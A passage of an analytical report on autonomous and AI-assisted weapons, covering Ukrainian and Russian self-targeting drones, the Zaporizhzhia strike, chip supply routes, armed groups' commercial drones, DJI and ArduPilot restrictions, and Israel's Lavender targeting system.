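Ukrainian officials describe full autonomy as the goal and a human decision as the rule. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", and The Cipher Brief describes full drone autonomy as the ultimate objective. In May 2025, when Fedorov was still minister for digital transformation, he announced a "mothership" drone that could find, identify and strike targets by itself with two FPVs up to 300 kilometres away. The Institute for the Study of War cautioned that it was unclear how autonomous the drone really was. Euromaidan Press reported that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 humans would be fully or partly removed from decisions about engaging targets.

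Manufacturers talk the same way. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Azhniuk says a soldier will eventually press a button in a smartphone app and the drone will find the target, drop explosives and assess the damage. UNITED24 Media describes his company's five-stage plan, which starts with terminal guidance and ends with drones that take off, land and fly in swarms on their own. TFL-1 is the first product in that plan.

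In its September announcement, however, the ministry said that it and Brave1 adhere to ethical principles and that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Brave1 added that soldiers will decide on each mission whether to use automatic guidance, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль*, although the headline describes a drone that finds and destroys the target by itself. CSIS found the same position in its interviews. Ukrainian forces wanted as much autonomy as possible in every function, with human input limited to the decision to engage. Operators could override the automatic functions, but a pilot can do so only while he has a link to the drone.

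Ukraine's air defence already has two versions of the rule. With the Shahed interceptors, the operator still chooses the target, although Fedorov says in Hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds* that 95% of the process is automated. The Cipher Brief describes another interceptor, the Octopus, which is designed to work without a person approving each interception, because waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Human approval is easiest to give up here because the targets are drones with nobody on board. But the Octopus means that Ukraine's rule has exceptions, and that the need for speed can justify one.

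Human control over the decision can also weaken before a pilot sees the target. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras. The Cipher Brief reports that it can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or about one every 50 seconds. Officials say that people still check the results and that the software filters without replacing their judgement. How much checking each result gets depends on how many people do it, and the army is short of people.

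It is also unclear what the person must decide. A pilot who marks a lorry on his screen has plainly decided to strike it. If an operator sends a Hornet to a grid square and the software marks the lorry, the ministry can still say that a human decided to strike, because a human launched the drone at that square. CSIS found that Ukraine's laws and official policy did not define autonomy or autonomous weapons, so the armed forces could move from marking vehicles to marking squares without changing a rule.

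## Drones that chose their own targets: Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish-made quadcopter, the Kargu-2, might have operated autonomously in Libya. People still cite the case as a possible first killing by an autonomous drone, but nobody confirmed a death, as the Ukrainian news site Glavcom notes in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. An operator can usually also fly a drone that has an autonomous mode, so finding one on a battlefield does not prove that it chose its own target.

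The evidence from Ukraine is stronger. It includes a drone maker's admission, aircraft that came down nearly intact, and a computer whose contents investigators could read, but most of it still comes from people with a stake in the story.

### A test near Bakhmut

At a Ukrainian embassy press event in June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had let drones kill soldiers without human control about two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. A military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched the area and attacked what their software recognised. Nobody could see their video or call them back. Piloted drones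 later checked the result and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If this is accurate, the software selected its targets in the full sense of the Red Cross definition. People chose an area, and the software determined whether to attack anything there and what to attack.

Little supports the story apart from Kokhanovskyy's word. Glavcom reports that no recording of the attack exists. Glavnoe.in.ua, another Ukrainian site, adds that he was not present and attributes the test to an unnamed unit. Kyiv has not confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test around mid-2024. Kokhanovskyy placed it during counteroffensive operations, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, so he may have meant a smaller local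 attack.

Some test of this kind probably took place, but what it achieved is less certain. Kokhanovskyy supplies this kind of technology, so he has a commercial reason to make it sound deadly, and "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" is close to a sales pitch. But he was admitting to something his government forbids, at an event its embassy had arranged. He also said that Ukraine never used the method more widely, which he would be unlikely to add if he were inventing a success.

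Even in his account, it is an inference that the drones caused the deaths. Pilots flew over the area later and saw the results, but nobody watched the ten drones strike. This part of the front was heavily contested, so other weapons could have killed the soldiers or destroyed the truck.

If the figures are accurate, they amount to about three targets for ten drones, or fewer if the soldiers were in the truck. That is somewhat better than the success rates reported for ordinary drones under jamming, but much worse than the rate one good unit claimed for its piloted drones. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. He may be right, but a single launch of ten drones can't settle the question without a comparison to piloted drones attacking the same ground.

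### The rule behind the test

Kokhanovskyy said the technology was not used more widely because Ukraine's Ministry of Defence bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. According to Glavcom, the rule is that a person must take part in identifying and confirming the target. This is more plausible than Small Wars Journal's description of a ban on any use of AI in the final stage, which can't be right because it would outlaw the target lock that the ministry buys in quantity. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a drone regiment that had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control and does not use drones that select and attack targets by themselves.

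The ban seems to have had some effect. One unit broke it, if it was already in force, but other units did not follow, although the method apparently worked and the army was short of pilots. This suggests that a military rule can hold even after someone shows that breaking it brings an advantage.

Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban, so it may not last. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had by then lost his post as defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. There are no reports of deaths from those tests. Tom's Hardware describes the ban as covering attacks on people. On that reading, the Crimean tests complied with it, but fuel depots have workers and military vehicles have crews, so the distinction between attacking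 equipment and attacking people is hard to maintain in practice.

### Russia's V2U

Ukraine recovers Russian drones, so there is physical evidence of what they carry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examines the V2U, a small attack drone that Russia has used in combat since February 2025. Early V2Us, which Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025, carried mobile network modems, so an operator could at least sometimes reach them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they did carry a computer powerful enough to recognise objects in video.

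Russia's engineers removed the modem from the later V2U, which left the enemy no link to jam but also left the operator no way to stop an attack. Jamming can also cut a pilot off from his drone, but he loses control against his will, whereas with the later V2U someone decided before launch that no person would have any control afterward.

The missing modem is strong evidence that the V2U flies without a pilot, but weaker evidence that it picks its own targets, because a drone with no link could fly to fixed coordinates and dive, as a cruise missile does. CSIS bases its claim about targets on Ukrainian technical examinations, intelligence reports and the drones' behaviour in the air. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

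In May 2025, by one report, seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones chose the target themselves, and even did so as a group. This is its most striking example but also its least certain, because V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected all seven. CSIS also acknowledges that its explanation of how the drones coordinate without radio is an inference. The drones from the autumn are better evidence of autonomy than this attack.

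### The strike of 6 July 2026

In May 2026, after months of trials with the V2U, Russia began test flights of a self-targeting version of a much more common drone, the Molniya. Volunteers had designed the Molniya in garages, and the Russian state paid to mass-produce it. CSIS reports that the first version cost about $300 and that Russia launched roughly 2,200 of a later model in September 2025 alone. Every mass-produced version already had target lock, though its software could not identify what it was following. The self-targeting version needed new software that could, but Russia was already building the aircraft in the thousands.

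On 24 August 2026 the New York Times published an investigation into a Molniya drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the investigation's evidence point by point, and other outlets add details.

On 6 July, Russian operators launched about six drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. They had loaded each drone's computer with images of the terrain, which it could compare with the view from its camera to stay on course. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator and transmitted no radio signals.

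As the drone approached the station, its software was supposed to find its own aim point. Investigators believe it was looking for propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. Ukraine's state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

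The findings about this drone do not all rest on the same kind of evidence.

| Finding | What supports it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No operator could contact the drones | Wreckage without antennas; air defence officers detected no radio signals | Physical, as reported by Ukrainian officials |
| Drones of this type carried a computer suited to recognising objects | Reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones; Nvidia identified them from the pictures | Physical, checked by outsiders |
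| Developers had trained the software to attack particular kinds of object | Ukrainian specialists read the code, which had no encryption | Claim by one party to the war |
| This drone was heading for a propane tank that its software had picked | The code, the route and the missing antennas | Inference |

The drone that killed three people was not one of the two that reporters photographed, and its wreckage does not appear in the Times article. Accounts also differ on which drone's computer the specialists read. According to Meduza, Ukrainian officials said it came from the drone that struck the city, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the modules were in the wreckage of other drones. If the code came from another drone, the conclusion also depends on both drones having the same programming, which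 is plausible for drones of one type in the same series of attacks.

Even the right code would show only what the drone was able to recognise. A flight log might show what it recognised on that flight, but no account of the investigation mentions one. The crash doesn't show this either, because a drone that recognised nothing and simply flew to the petrol station's coordinates could have hit the same wall.

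The software probably chose its own target, though this is not proven. Before the attack, when there were no deaths to explain, Ukraine had already reported similar wreckage with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. The city's defenders have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, which suggests they believe the drones search for these tanks. However, Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting, and Ukraine has reasons to publicise a Russian autonomous weapon, including its campaign for tighter sanctions on electronics.

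The people died because the drone flew into a building, not, as far as anyone knows, because it mistook them for a tank. A pilot with working video would probably have seen the building, but a pilot who had just lost his video might have hit it too, and so might a drone that could not choose targets. A rule that only forbids software from selecting targets would not have prevented this kind of accident, though a rule requiring a pilot to watch the whole approach might have.

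### How much the operators had already chosen

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said "machines are making decisions to strike".

Whether that is true depends on what the operators set before launch, and accounts of the same investigation disagree about this. Meduza and The Insider write that the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station. The Hindustan Times also says they launched it towards the station, but describes this as sending it to an area without designating a target. If Meduza and The Insider are right, people chose the site and decided to strike it, accepting the risk to the apartment building beside it, and the software only chose where on the site to hit. At Bakhmut, the software had a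 whole section of the front to search, and presumably nobody would have died if it had recognised nothing there.

The Zaporizhzhia drone still fits the Red Cross definition, which sets no minimum size for the area in which a weapon searches for its target. A person picked the petrol station, and the software picked the tank. Either can accurately be called the target, so any rule that depends on that word can leave unclear whether a person or the software chose it.

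A narrow search area limits what the software can get wrong. An operator who sends a drone to one petrol station has ruled out hitting the school across town, whereas one who sends it to a large grid square may not have. But a narrow area doesn't replace a last look at the scene. A pilot who marks a propane tank on his screen may see a family standing next to it. Software trained to find propane tanks will target it whether or not anybody is there, unless its developers also trained it to detect people and call off the strike.

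In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, the legal commentator Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". International criminal law requires intent tied to a particular attack, so he expects that a commander whose drone kills unforeseeably and out of anyone's sight will probably escape prosecution. He acknowledges the opposing view that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for what it does, but thinks this is hard to apply when no person takes part in the final choice.

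His argument fits an attack like the one near Bakhmut better than the one in Zaporizhzhia. Even without knowing what the software detected in Zaporizhzhia, a court could ask why somebody sent explosives to a petrol station beside an apartment building, and an explosion near the building was foreseeable. The gap he describes would be wider for an attack like the one near Bakhmut, where people chose only an area. If a drone there had killed a medic or a soldier trying to surrender, its operators could truthfully have said that they never saw the victim.

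It would also have been difficult to find out what happened. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because the computer was unencrypted, which the makers of the next version could easily correct.

### Why supply limits did not prevent it

The computer in the recovered drones is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and cameras with prices starting at $249. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, that they are not available in Russia and that it did not design them for military use. It added that many resellers offer used ones and that it cannot track a product after the sale. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four Russian weapons: the V2U, the Molniya, an upgraded Shahed drone and the S-71M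 cruise missile.

Tom's Hardware reports that US export controls cover the large AI chips used in data centres but not small modules like this one. Western sanctions restrict what companies may sell to Russia, but when a product is freely sold almost everywhere else, banning sales to one country mostly means that buyers there go through a middleman. The Insider reports that markings on the module from the S-71M date it to March 2025, about three years after the West imposed sweeping restrictions, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

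Price isn't much of an obstacle either. Even at full retail, the cheapest Jetson Orin and the original $300 Molniya together cost about $550. CSIS gives a common estimate of $50,000 for a Lancet, the Russian attack drone whose target lock failed in early 2024. For the price of one Lancet, Russia could buy about 90 Molniyas with a Jetson Orin for each, although later Molniya models cost more.

The Jetson is one of many foreign parts. CSIS used a database of more than 5,350 electronic components that Ukrainian military intelligence had recovered from Russian weapons by January 2026. It identified 705 drone components that could support AI functions and sorted them by the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters.

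| Type of component | Number | US share | Other shares that CSIS gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands about 8% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | none |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | China about 16%, Japan about 15%, Netherlands under 14% |

American companies therefore made more than half of the total, and Chinese companies made less than 9%. The count includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, as well as motion sensors that any drone needs to fly straight, so the 705 parts did not necessarily come from autonomous weapons. It also covers only what Ukraine recovered and catalogued. CSIS says that the presence of such components does not prove that a drone was autonomous.

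It is also hard to tell from the location of a manufacturer's headquarters who sold the part to Russia. According to CSIS, China has become the main route for Western chips into Russia, partly because direct Western exports fell sharply after 2022 while shipments from China and Hong Kong rose. The Insider cites Ukrainian authorities who estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. An American company can comply with every rule and still have its product end up in a Molniya, because the product can change hands several times before someone sells it to Russia.

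According to the Hindustan Times, two international export regimes, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, do not cover autonomy software for small drones or the small chips that run it. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, restricts delivery systems by payload and range. Its strictest category starts at 500 kilograms carried over 300 kilometres. The V2U is far below that threshold, since it carries up to three kilograms and its electric version flies 40 to 60 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, and its members extended it to surveillance and intrusion software in 2013.

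Governments can add software to export control lists, as Wassenaar's 2013 extension shows. Small chips would be harder to control, since a rule strict enough to keep them from Russian workshops would also affect the students and startups who buy most of them, and used modules would stay in circulation for years. Targeting software need not be large or advanced. According to the Hindustan Times, a program that recognises a single class of object can run on a consumer board. Export rules would not cover such a program if Russian developers wrote it at home, because it would not cross a border.

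## Commercial drones in the hands of armed groups

Armed groups have used consumer drones as weapons for about a decade. The largest manufacturer opposes this, but makers' limits on weapon use have done little to stop it. People still appear to fly almost all of these drones and choose their targets, mostly because the groups have had little need for software to do either.

### From Mosul to the Sahel

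Hezbollah and Hamas were flying drones before 2014, with Iranian help. Islamic State had no such support and bought its drones commercially. According to *On the Horizon*, a 2025 article in the West Point counterterrorism journal *CTC Sentinel*, the group used legitimate businesses as fronts to buy and ship drones and parts, and it standardised the drones' munitions. In the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its fighters used drones to track enemy positions and map routes for car bombs through crowded streets. The group also modified commercial drones to drop grenades and mortar shells, and exaggerated their effectiveness in its propaganda.

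Other groups copied these methods after 2018 but mostly did not go beyond them. *On the Horizon* calls this period a plateau and names one exception, the Houthis in Yemen, who fly long-range drones. These are a different class of aircraft from shop-bought quadcopters, and a consumer manufacturer's terms of sale hardly apply to them. The article predicted that the war in Ukraine would end the plateau.

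In the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara, the plateau seems to have ended. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) dates the region's first documented drone strike by an armed group to September 2023, when JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped explosives on a militia camp in central Mali. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg rebel group, began drone attacks ten months later and soon overtook JNIM in capability. By June 2025 the FLA was flying FPV drones with anti-tank warheads, and in March 2026 it sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport. JNIM still attacks more often than any other group in the region, but it has shown no new capability for over a year. It increasingly drops explosives because drones that drop their load can be reused.

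Criminal groups in Latin America also use commercial drones as weapons. Mexico's Jalisco and Sinaloa cartels have used armed drones for years, and Jalisco has a special unit called "Operadores de Drones", according to El Periódico's *Drones, guerrillas, narcos y terroristas* (2026). In late 2025 the Comando Vermelho gang used small consumer drones carrying grenades to fight off a police raid in Rio de Janeiro in which more than 120 people died. *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America* (Amaya, 2026) describes footage, apparently from the same raid, of a bomb falling towards the security forces.

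The armed opposition to Myanmar's military government is one of the few non-state forces that have launched drones on the scale of the Gao attack. Lyammouri and Milnes name only two others, Hezbollah and Hamas.

### What the counts measure

The broadest count comes from ACLED, which records individual incidents of political violence from news and other public reports. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) lists 469 non-state groups, including insurgents, militias, gangs and cartels, that used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025, and groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year.

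The total of 469 groups counts a gang that dropped one grenade the same as the Houthis. Attacks are much more concentrated than groups. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) places more than 90% of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa. ACLED's numbers are a poor fit for the exponential growth it describes since 2020. If 58 groups were new in 2025, the other 411 had started earlier. If most of those started within the five-year window, up to 100 new groups a year had been using drones before 2025, so the spread to new groups may have slowed.

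Counts of attacks vary widely by source. The Guardian reports figures for Colombia from both ACLED and the defence ministry, and the ministry's are more than twice as high for 2025. ADF Magazine, a US military publication about Africa, cites analysts who recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks on the continent in 2025. Lyammouri and Milnes collected 245 incidents over 34 months in just seven African countries, an average of about 86 a year.

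| Count by | Place and period | Number | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | World, five years to December 2025 | 469 groups | At least one drone attack |
| Lyammouri and Milnes | Seven African countries, September 2023 to July 2026 | 245 incidents | Armed-group drone incidents in public reports |
| Analysts cited by ADF Magazine | Africa, 2025 | Nearly 60 attacks | Drone attacks by insurgents |
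| ACLED, in The Guardian | Colombia, 2025 | 149 attacks | Events in ACLED's data |
| Defence ministry, in The Guardian | Colombia, 2025 | 333 attacks | The ministry's own records |

ACLED and the ministry recorded more drone attacks in Colombia in 2025 than in 2024, when ACLED counted 38 and the ministry 61. The attacks reached 41 municipalities in 2025, up from 12 the year before.

Lyammouri and Milnes explain their method in the most detail. They fed public reports into a custom AI model, which used fixed rules to extract the facts of each case and flagged inconsistencies for analysts to check. Where the reports did not give the number of drones or the pilot's skill, they estimated a range. Their count of incidents is therefore more reliable than their description of what happened in each one. None of these datasets would include a drone that crashed before anybody noticed it.

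### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI is the world's largest maker of commercial drones. It introduced its geofencing system in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for consumer drones. According to Fortune (2015), the system compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user near a restricted area and stopped the drone from entering it.

On 13 January 2025 DJI replaced that map in the United States with official data from the Federal Aviation Administration. The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but can fly on. DJI (2025) said that aviation authorities had since drawn up their own zones, that drones now broadcast an identification signal that makes enforcement easier, and that the operator bears final responsibility. The company had made the same change in the UK, Belgium, Germany and France a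 year earlier, which makes the regulatory explanation more believable. American restrictions on DJI may still have played a part, but heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* calls this unclear.

DJI designed its geofencing system to stop pilots from accidentally flying into restricted airspace, such as around airports, prisons and government buildings. It probably worked, although the company's announcement gives no figure for the flights it stopped. Newsshooter quotes DJI's view that the system was always "an educational – not an enforcement – tool". A determined owner could bypass it. It also checked only a drone's location, not what it carried, so it would not stop an armed group from attacking anywhere outside the mapped zones.

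In 2022, DJI offered to create a zone that would block all its drones from entering Ukraine, according to NextShark's *Drone maker DJI becomes first Chinese company to openly halt business*. The block would have applied to Ukrainian soldiers and rescue workers as well as Russian troops, and both armies continued to fly DJI drones.

The geofence differs from the limits in the Ukrainian cases because it let software overrule the pilot. DJI's removal of it may make careless or malicious flights easier, but it shifted control from the software to the pilot.

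### The halt to sales in Russia and Ukraine

On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended all its business in Russia and Ukraine, after reports that both armies were using its drones. In a written statement, it tied the suspension to a review of "compliance requirements in various jurisdictions" (DroneDJ, 2022). A spokesman gave another reason, telling Fortune that DJI "abhors any use of our drones to cause harm" and wanted to help ensure that nobody used them in combat (Gordon, 2022). A week earlier, the company had said it opposed attempts to mount munitions on its products and had refused requests for customisation (ZDNet, *DJI temporarily suspends operations in Russia and Ukraine*).

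These steps were costly for a company whose government had tried to stay neutral, and a manufacturer can carry out a halt to its own sales. The halt ended DJI's direct business with two countries, but DJI could not recall the drones it had already sold there, and middlemen could still supply new ones, as they did with Nvidia's modules. *On the Horizon* counts thousands of DJI drones among the commercial equipment in the war. That figure covers the whole period, so it does not measure the halt's effect, but it rules out any large effect on the fighting.

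The people affected by the halt did not think they were misusing a product. The BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine* quotes a Ukrainian who said they were defending their country with civilian cars, phones and drones because "we don't have any other choice". A buyer who thinks this way will look for another supplier if the first refuses.

### ArduPilot and the raid on the bombers

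ArduPilot is a free autopilot program that hobbyists, researchers and companies use to keep drones and other vehicles stable and on course. Its source code is public, so anyone can copy and change it. Since January 2018 its development team has had a code of conduct, in which members pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". The code of conduct also lists changing the software to support weapons as unacceptable (ArduPilot, 2018), and the maintainers can reject such a contribution or ban the person who made it. The project later extended the rule to AI coding assistants, telling them never to write code that supports weapons.

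These rules bind contributors but not users, as the developers know. In a thread on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a member of the team wrote that they had voted to keep out of weapons but could do little beyond refusing support and publicity, and that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. Another participant had always "cringed a bit" at its support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because the same software can drop a bomb. A rule against writing weapons code does not exclude features like this, which are harmless in themselves.

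The best-known military use came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked Russian strategic bombers at airbases hundreds of miles from Ukraine. It smuggled more than 100 first-person-view drones into Russia and aimed them at four bases, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. Footage showed the drones running ArduPilot. Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*.

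The raid broke no rule that Ukraine had accepted. ArduPilot's code of conduct bars its main developers from working on weapons. This may slow down a user who wants their help, but a state security service can hire its own programmers. The project has kept the rule without difficulty, perhaps because its developers give up only work that they don't want to do. DJI's halt, by contrast, cost it sales in two countries.

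### A ban on weapons is not a limit on autonomy

ArduPilot's stated aim is "trusted, autonomous, unmanned vehicle systems for the peaceful benefit of all". Its developers want vehicles to act by themselves and object only to arming them. DJI also objects to its drones being used for harm, and they already fly home unaided when they lose contact with the controller. Neither maker had required its drones to remain strictly human-directed tools, so we cannot tell from the history of their rules whether such a requirement would hold.

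Skydio, an American drone manufacturer, says it will not put weapons on its drones and, separately, that it will oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its engineers are meanwhile working towards full automation of flight. A customer who attaches a grenade to a drone and flies it by hand defeats the purpose of the first commitment but not the second.

Armed groups have broken the first kind of limit hundreds of times. The evidence on whether they have broken the second is quite different.

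### Has any group automated the attack?

There is no well-documented case of a non-state group using either target lock or autonomous target selection, but a few reports describe something close enough to this to need checking.

Eighteen pilots flew the 25 drones in the Gao attack, which is widely called a swarm. That word often means drones that coordinate among themselves, but Lyammouri and Milnes use it here to mean only a large coordinated launch. They note that the attack does not meet the NATO or US Homeland Security definitions, which require the aircraft to be autonomous and to communicate in flight.

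The paper also describes FLA footage in which operators adjust "the lock" after a first hit to strike a moving target again. Here "the lock" probably refers to the pilot keeping the target in view rather than to automatic target lock. The paper cites the footage as evidence of the operators' skill, which would make little sense if software were steering.

A third lead is weaker. In Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, Lyammouri says that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming. The article names an open-source language model, but mentions its use for training material, images and press releases, not for guiding drones. His longer study with Milnes, published later, documents no autonomous attack. El Periódico likewise opens with AI-equipped military drones and says such aircraft have reached guerrillas and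 traffickers, but its examples are devices such as consumer drones with explosives and a fibre-optic drone found five kilometres from Bogotá airport.

Given the absence of a known case, it is fairly safe to conclude that no armed group regularly uses autonomous target selection, but less safe to assume that nobody has ever tried a target-lock module. Target lock is hard for observers to detect, and few laboratories outside Ukraine take captured drones apart and publish what they find. Nigerian forces have recovered intact drones from Islamic State's West African branch, but most of what outsiders know comes from videos that the groups choose to release. However, these groups advertise their drones eagerly, and one that had a weapon able to select targets by itself would have a strong reason to boast about it, even if it exaggerated.

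### Why pilots still do the work

Defenders in the Sahel rarely jam drones. Lyammouri and Milnes found that they used a dedicated counter-drone measure in only ten of 245 cases. Reports mentioned jamming in just one of these, at Aguelhok in Mali in April 2026, and both drones still reached the target, most likely because they were controlled through fibre-optic cables. Jamming is probably more common than the reports show, since a drone that is jammed and falls in the desert leaves no attack to report, but pilots in the region can still usually rely on their radio links.

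That removes the main reason for autonomy, so even armed groups with no scruples about letting a machine choose targets can leave that choice to a person.

Hezbollah is a harder test because it faces an army with advanced electronic warfare. C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026) reports that Hezbollah too chose fibre-optic cable to get around the jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) describes how one drone finds a target, a commander approves the strike, and a second drone carries it out. This is closer to the human-in-the-loop ideal than some armies come, but the institute regards it as a slow routine typical of beginners and expects Hezbollah to improve on it. A commander could start to speed it up by letting pilots decide for themselves.

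Scarce skills are a less convincing explanation. Most groups lack the engineers to build a target-lock system, but a finished system reduces the skill a pilot needs. Among the attacks whose pilots they could assess, Lyammouri and Milnes attribute 43% to basic operators in 2025, down from about 71% in 2024. They estimate from Ukrainian data that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of training, or about 480 per pilot. Target lock would save much of that training, so an inexperienced group has more to gain from it than an experienced one.

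Such groups are also short of drones, and Lyammouri and Milnes think this limits them more than a lack of skill does. The FLA helped seize Kidal in April 2026 but released footage of only four drone strikes from the operation. A group with 18 pilots and 25 drones has little need for software that lets one pilot manage many drones. Better accuracy would still help it, since every miss uses up a drone it cannot easily replace.

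The remaining obstacle is obtaining the technology, and it may not last. In February 2026 the Swedish company Scaleout Systems demonstrated a drone whose software selected its own target while running on a computer board that hobbyists can buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The demonstration shows that the hardware is no barrier, but not that a cartel could do the same, because Scaleout is a specialist firm working with an arms manufacturer and a pilot stood by to take over. A group without engineers would need to buy a finished module, capture one or get one from an ally. ADF Magazine reports that the Houthis already work with al-Shabaab and Islamic State's Somali branch on drones.

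Fibre-optic drones give some idea of how long new drone technology takes to reach armed groups. The FLA had them by July 2025, about a year after Russia first used them in combat. Target lock came into wide use in Ukraine later than fibre-optic drones did, so armed groups may not have it yet.

Better defences could also increase demand for target lock. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated an integrated defence with jammers and interceptors that stopped about 90% of ordinary drones but only 51% of fibre-optic ones. They expect groups to respond to better defences by switching to fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. But a group that wanted to strike through heavy jamming, beyond the reach of a cable, would have the same reason Ukraine had to buy target lock.

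## Targeting software that only recommends: Israel's systems and Project Maven

Armed groups mostly let people choose targets because they have had little need for software that does so. The Israeli and US militaries do have targeting software, and both say that people make the final decisions. These decision-support systems are the closest military match to Karnofsky's tool AI. The arrangement fails if the people who approve the software's proposals stop examining them, even if the code stays the same.

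### From data to a strike

Software searches raw intelligence, such as satellite pictures, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, for objects or people that fit a pattern. It scores or ranks each match and produces a list. A person checks the entries, someone matches a weapon to each approved target, and a commander orders the strike.

A human reviewer can catch errors from the earlier steps only by checking something the software did not use or by examining the same material more carefully. A reviewer who sees only a name and a score can do little except trust the score.

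Project Maven, the US military's first AI project, began in 2017 with the first step in this chain. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, it was meant to help analysts sift through images and video from thousands of sensors. The essay predicts that software will take over more of the later steps. A drone might recognise a target, a decision-support system might then choose the weapon, and a missile battery's software might tell its crew where to move and when to fire. People would remain at several points but, according to the essay, could become the chokepoint, which would create the pressure Branwen predicted from Amdahl's law.

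### Lavender and The Gospel

On 3 April 2024, the Israeli news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. An earlier +972 report had described The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings to bomb and, according to The Conversation, generates these targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when a person marked by Lavender had gone home, often to his family.

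According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores went on a list of potential targets, which at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

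One officer told +972 that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the target was male, according to the extract published by Longreads (2024). The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. This kind of check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker whose data resembled a militant's.

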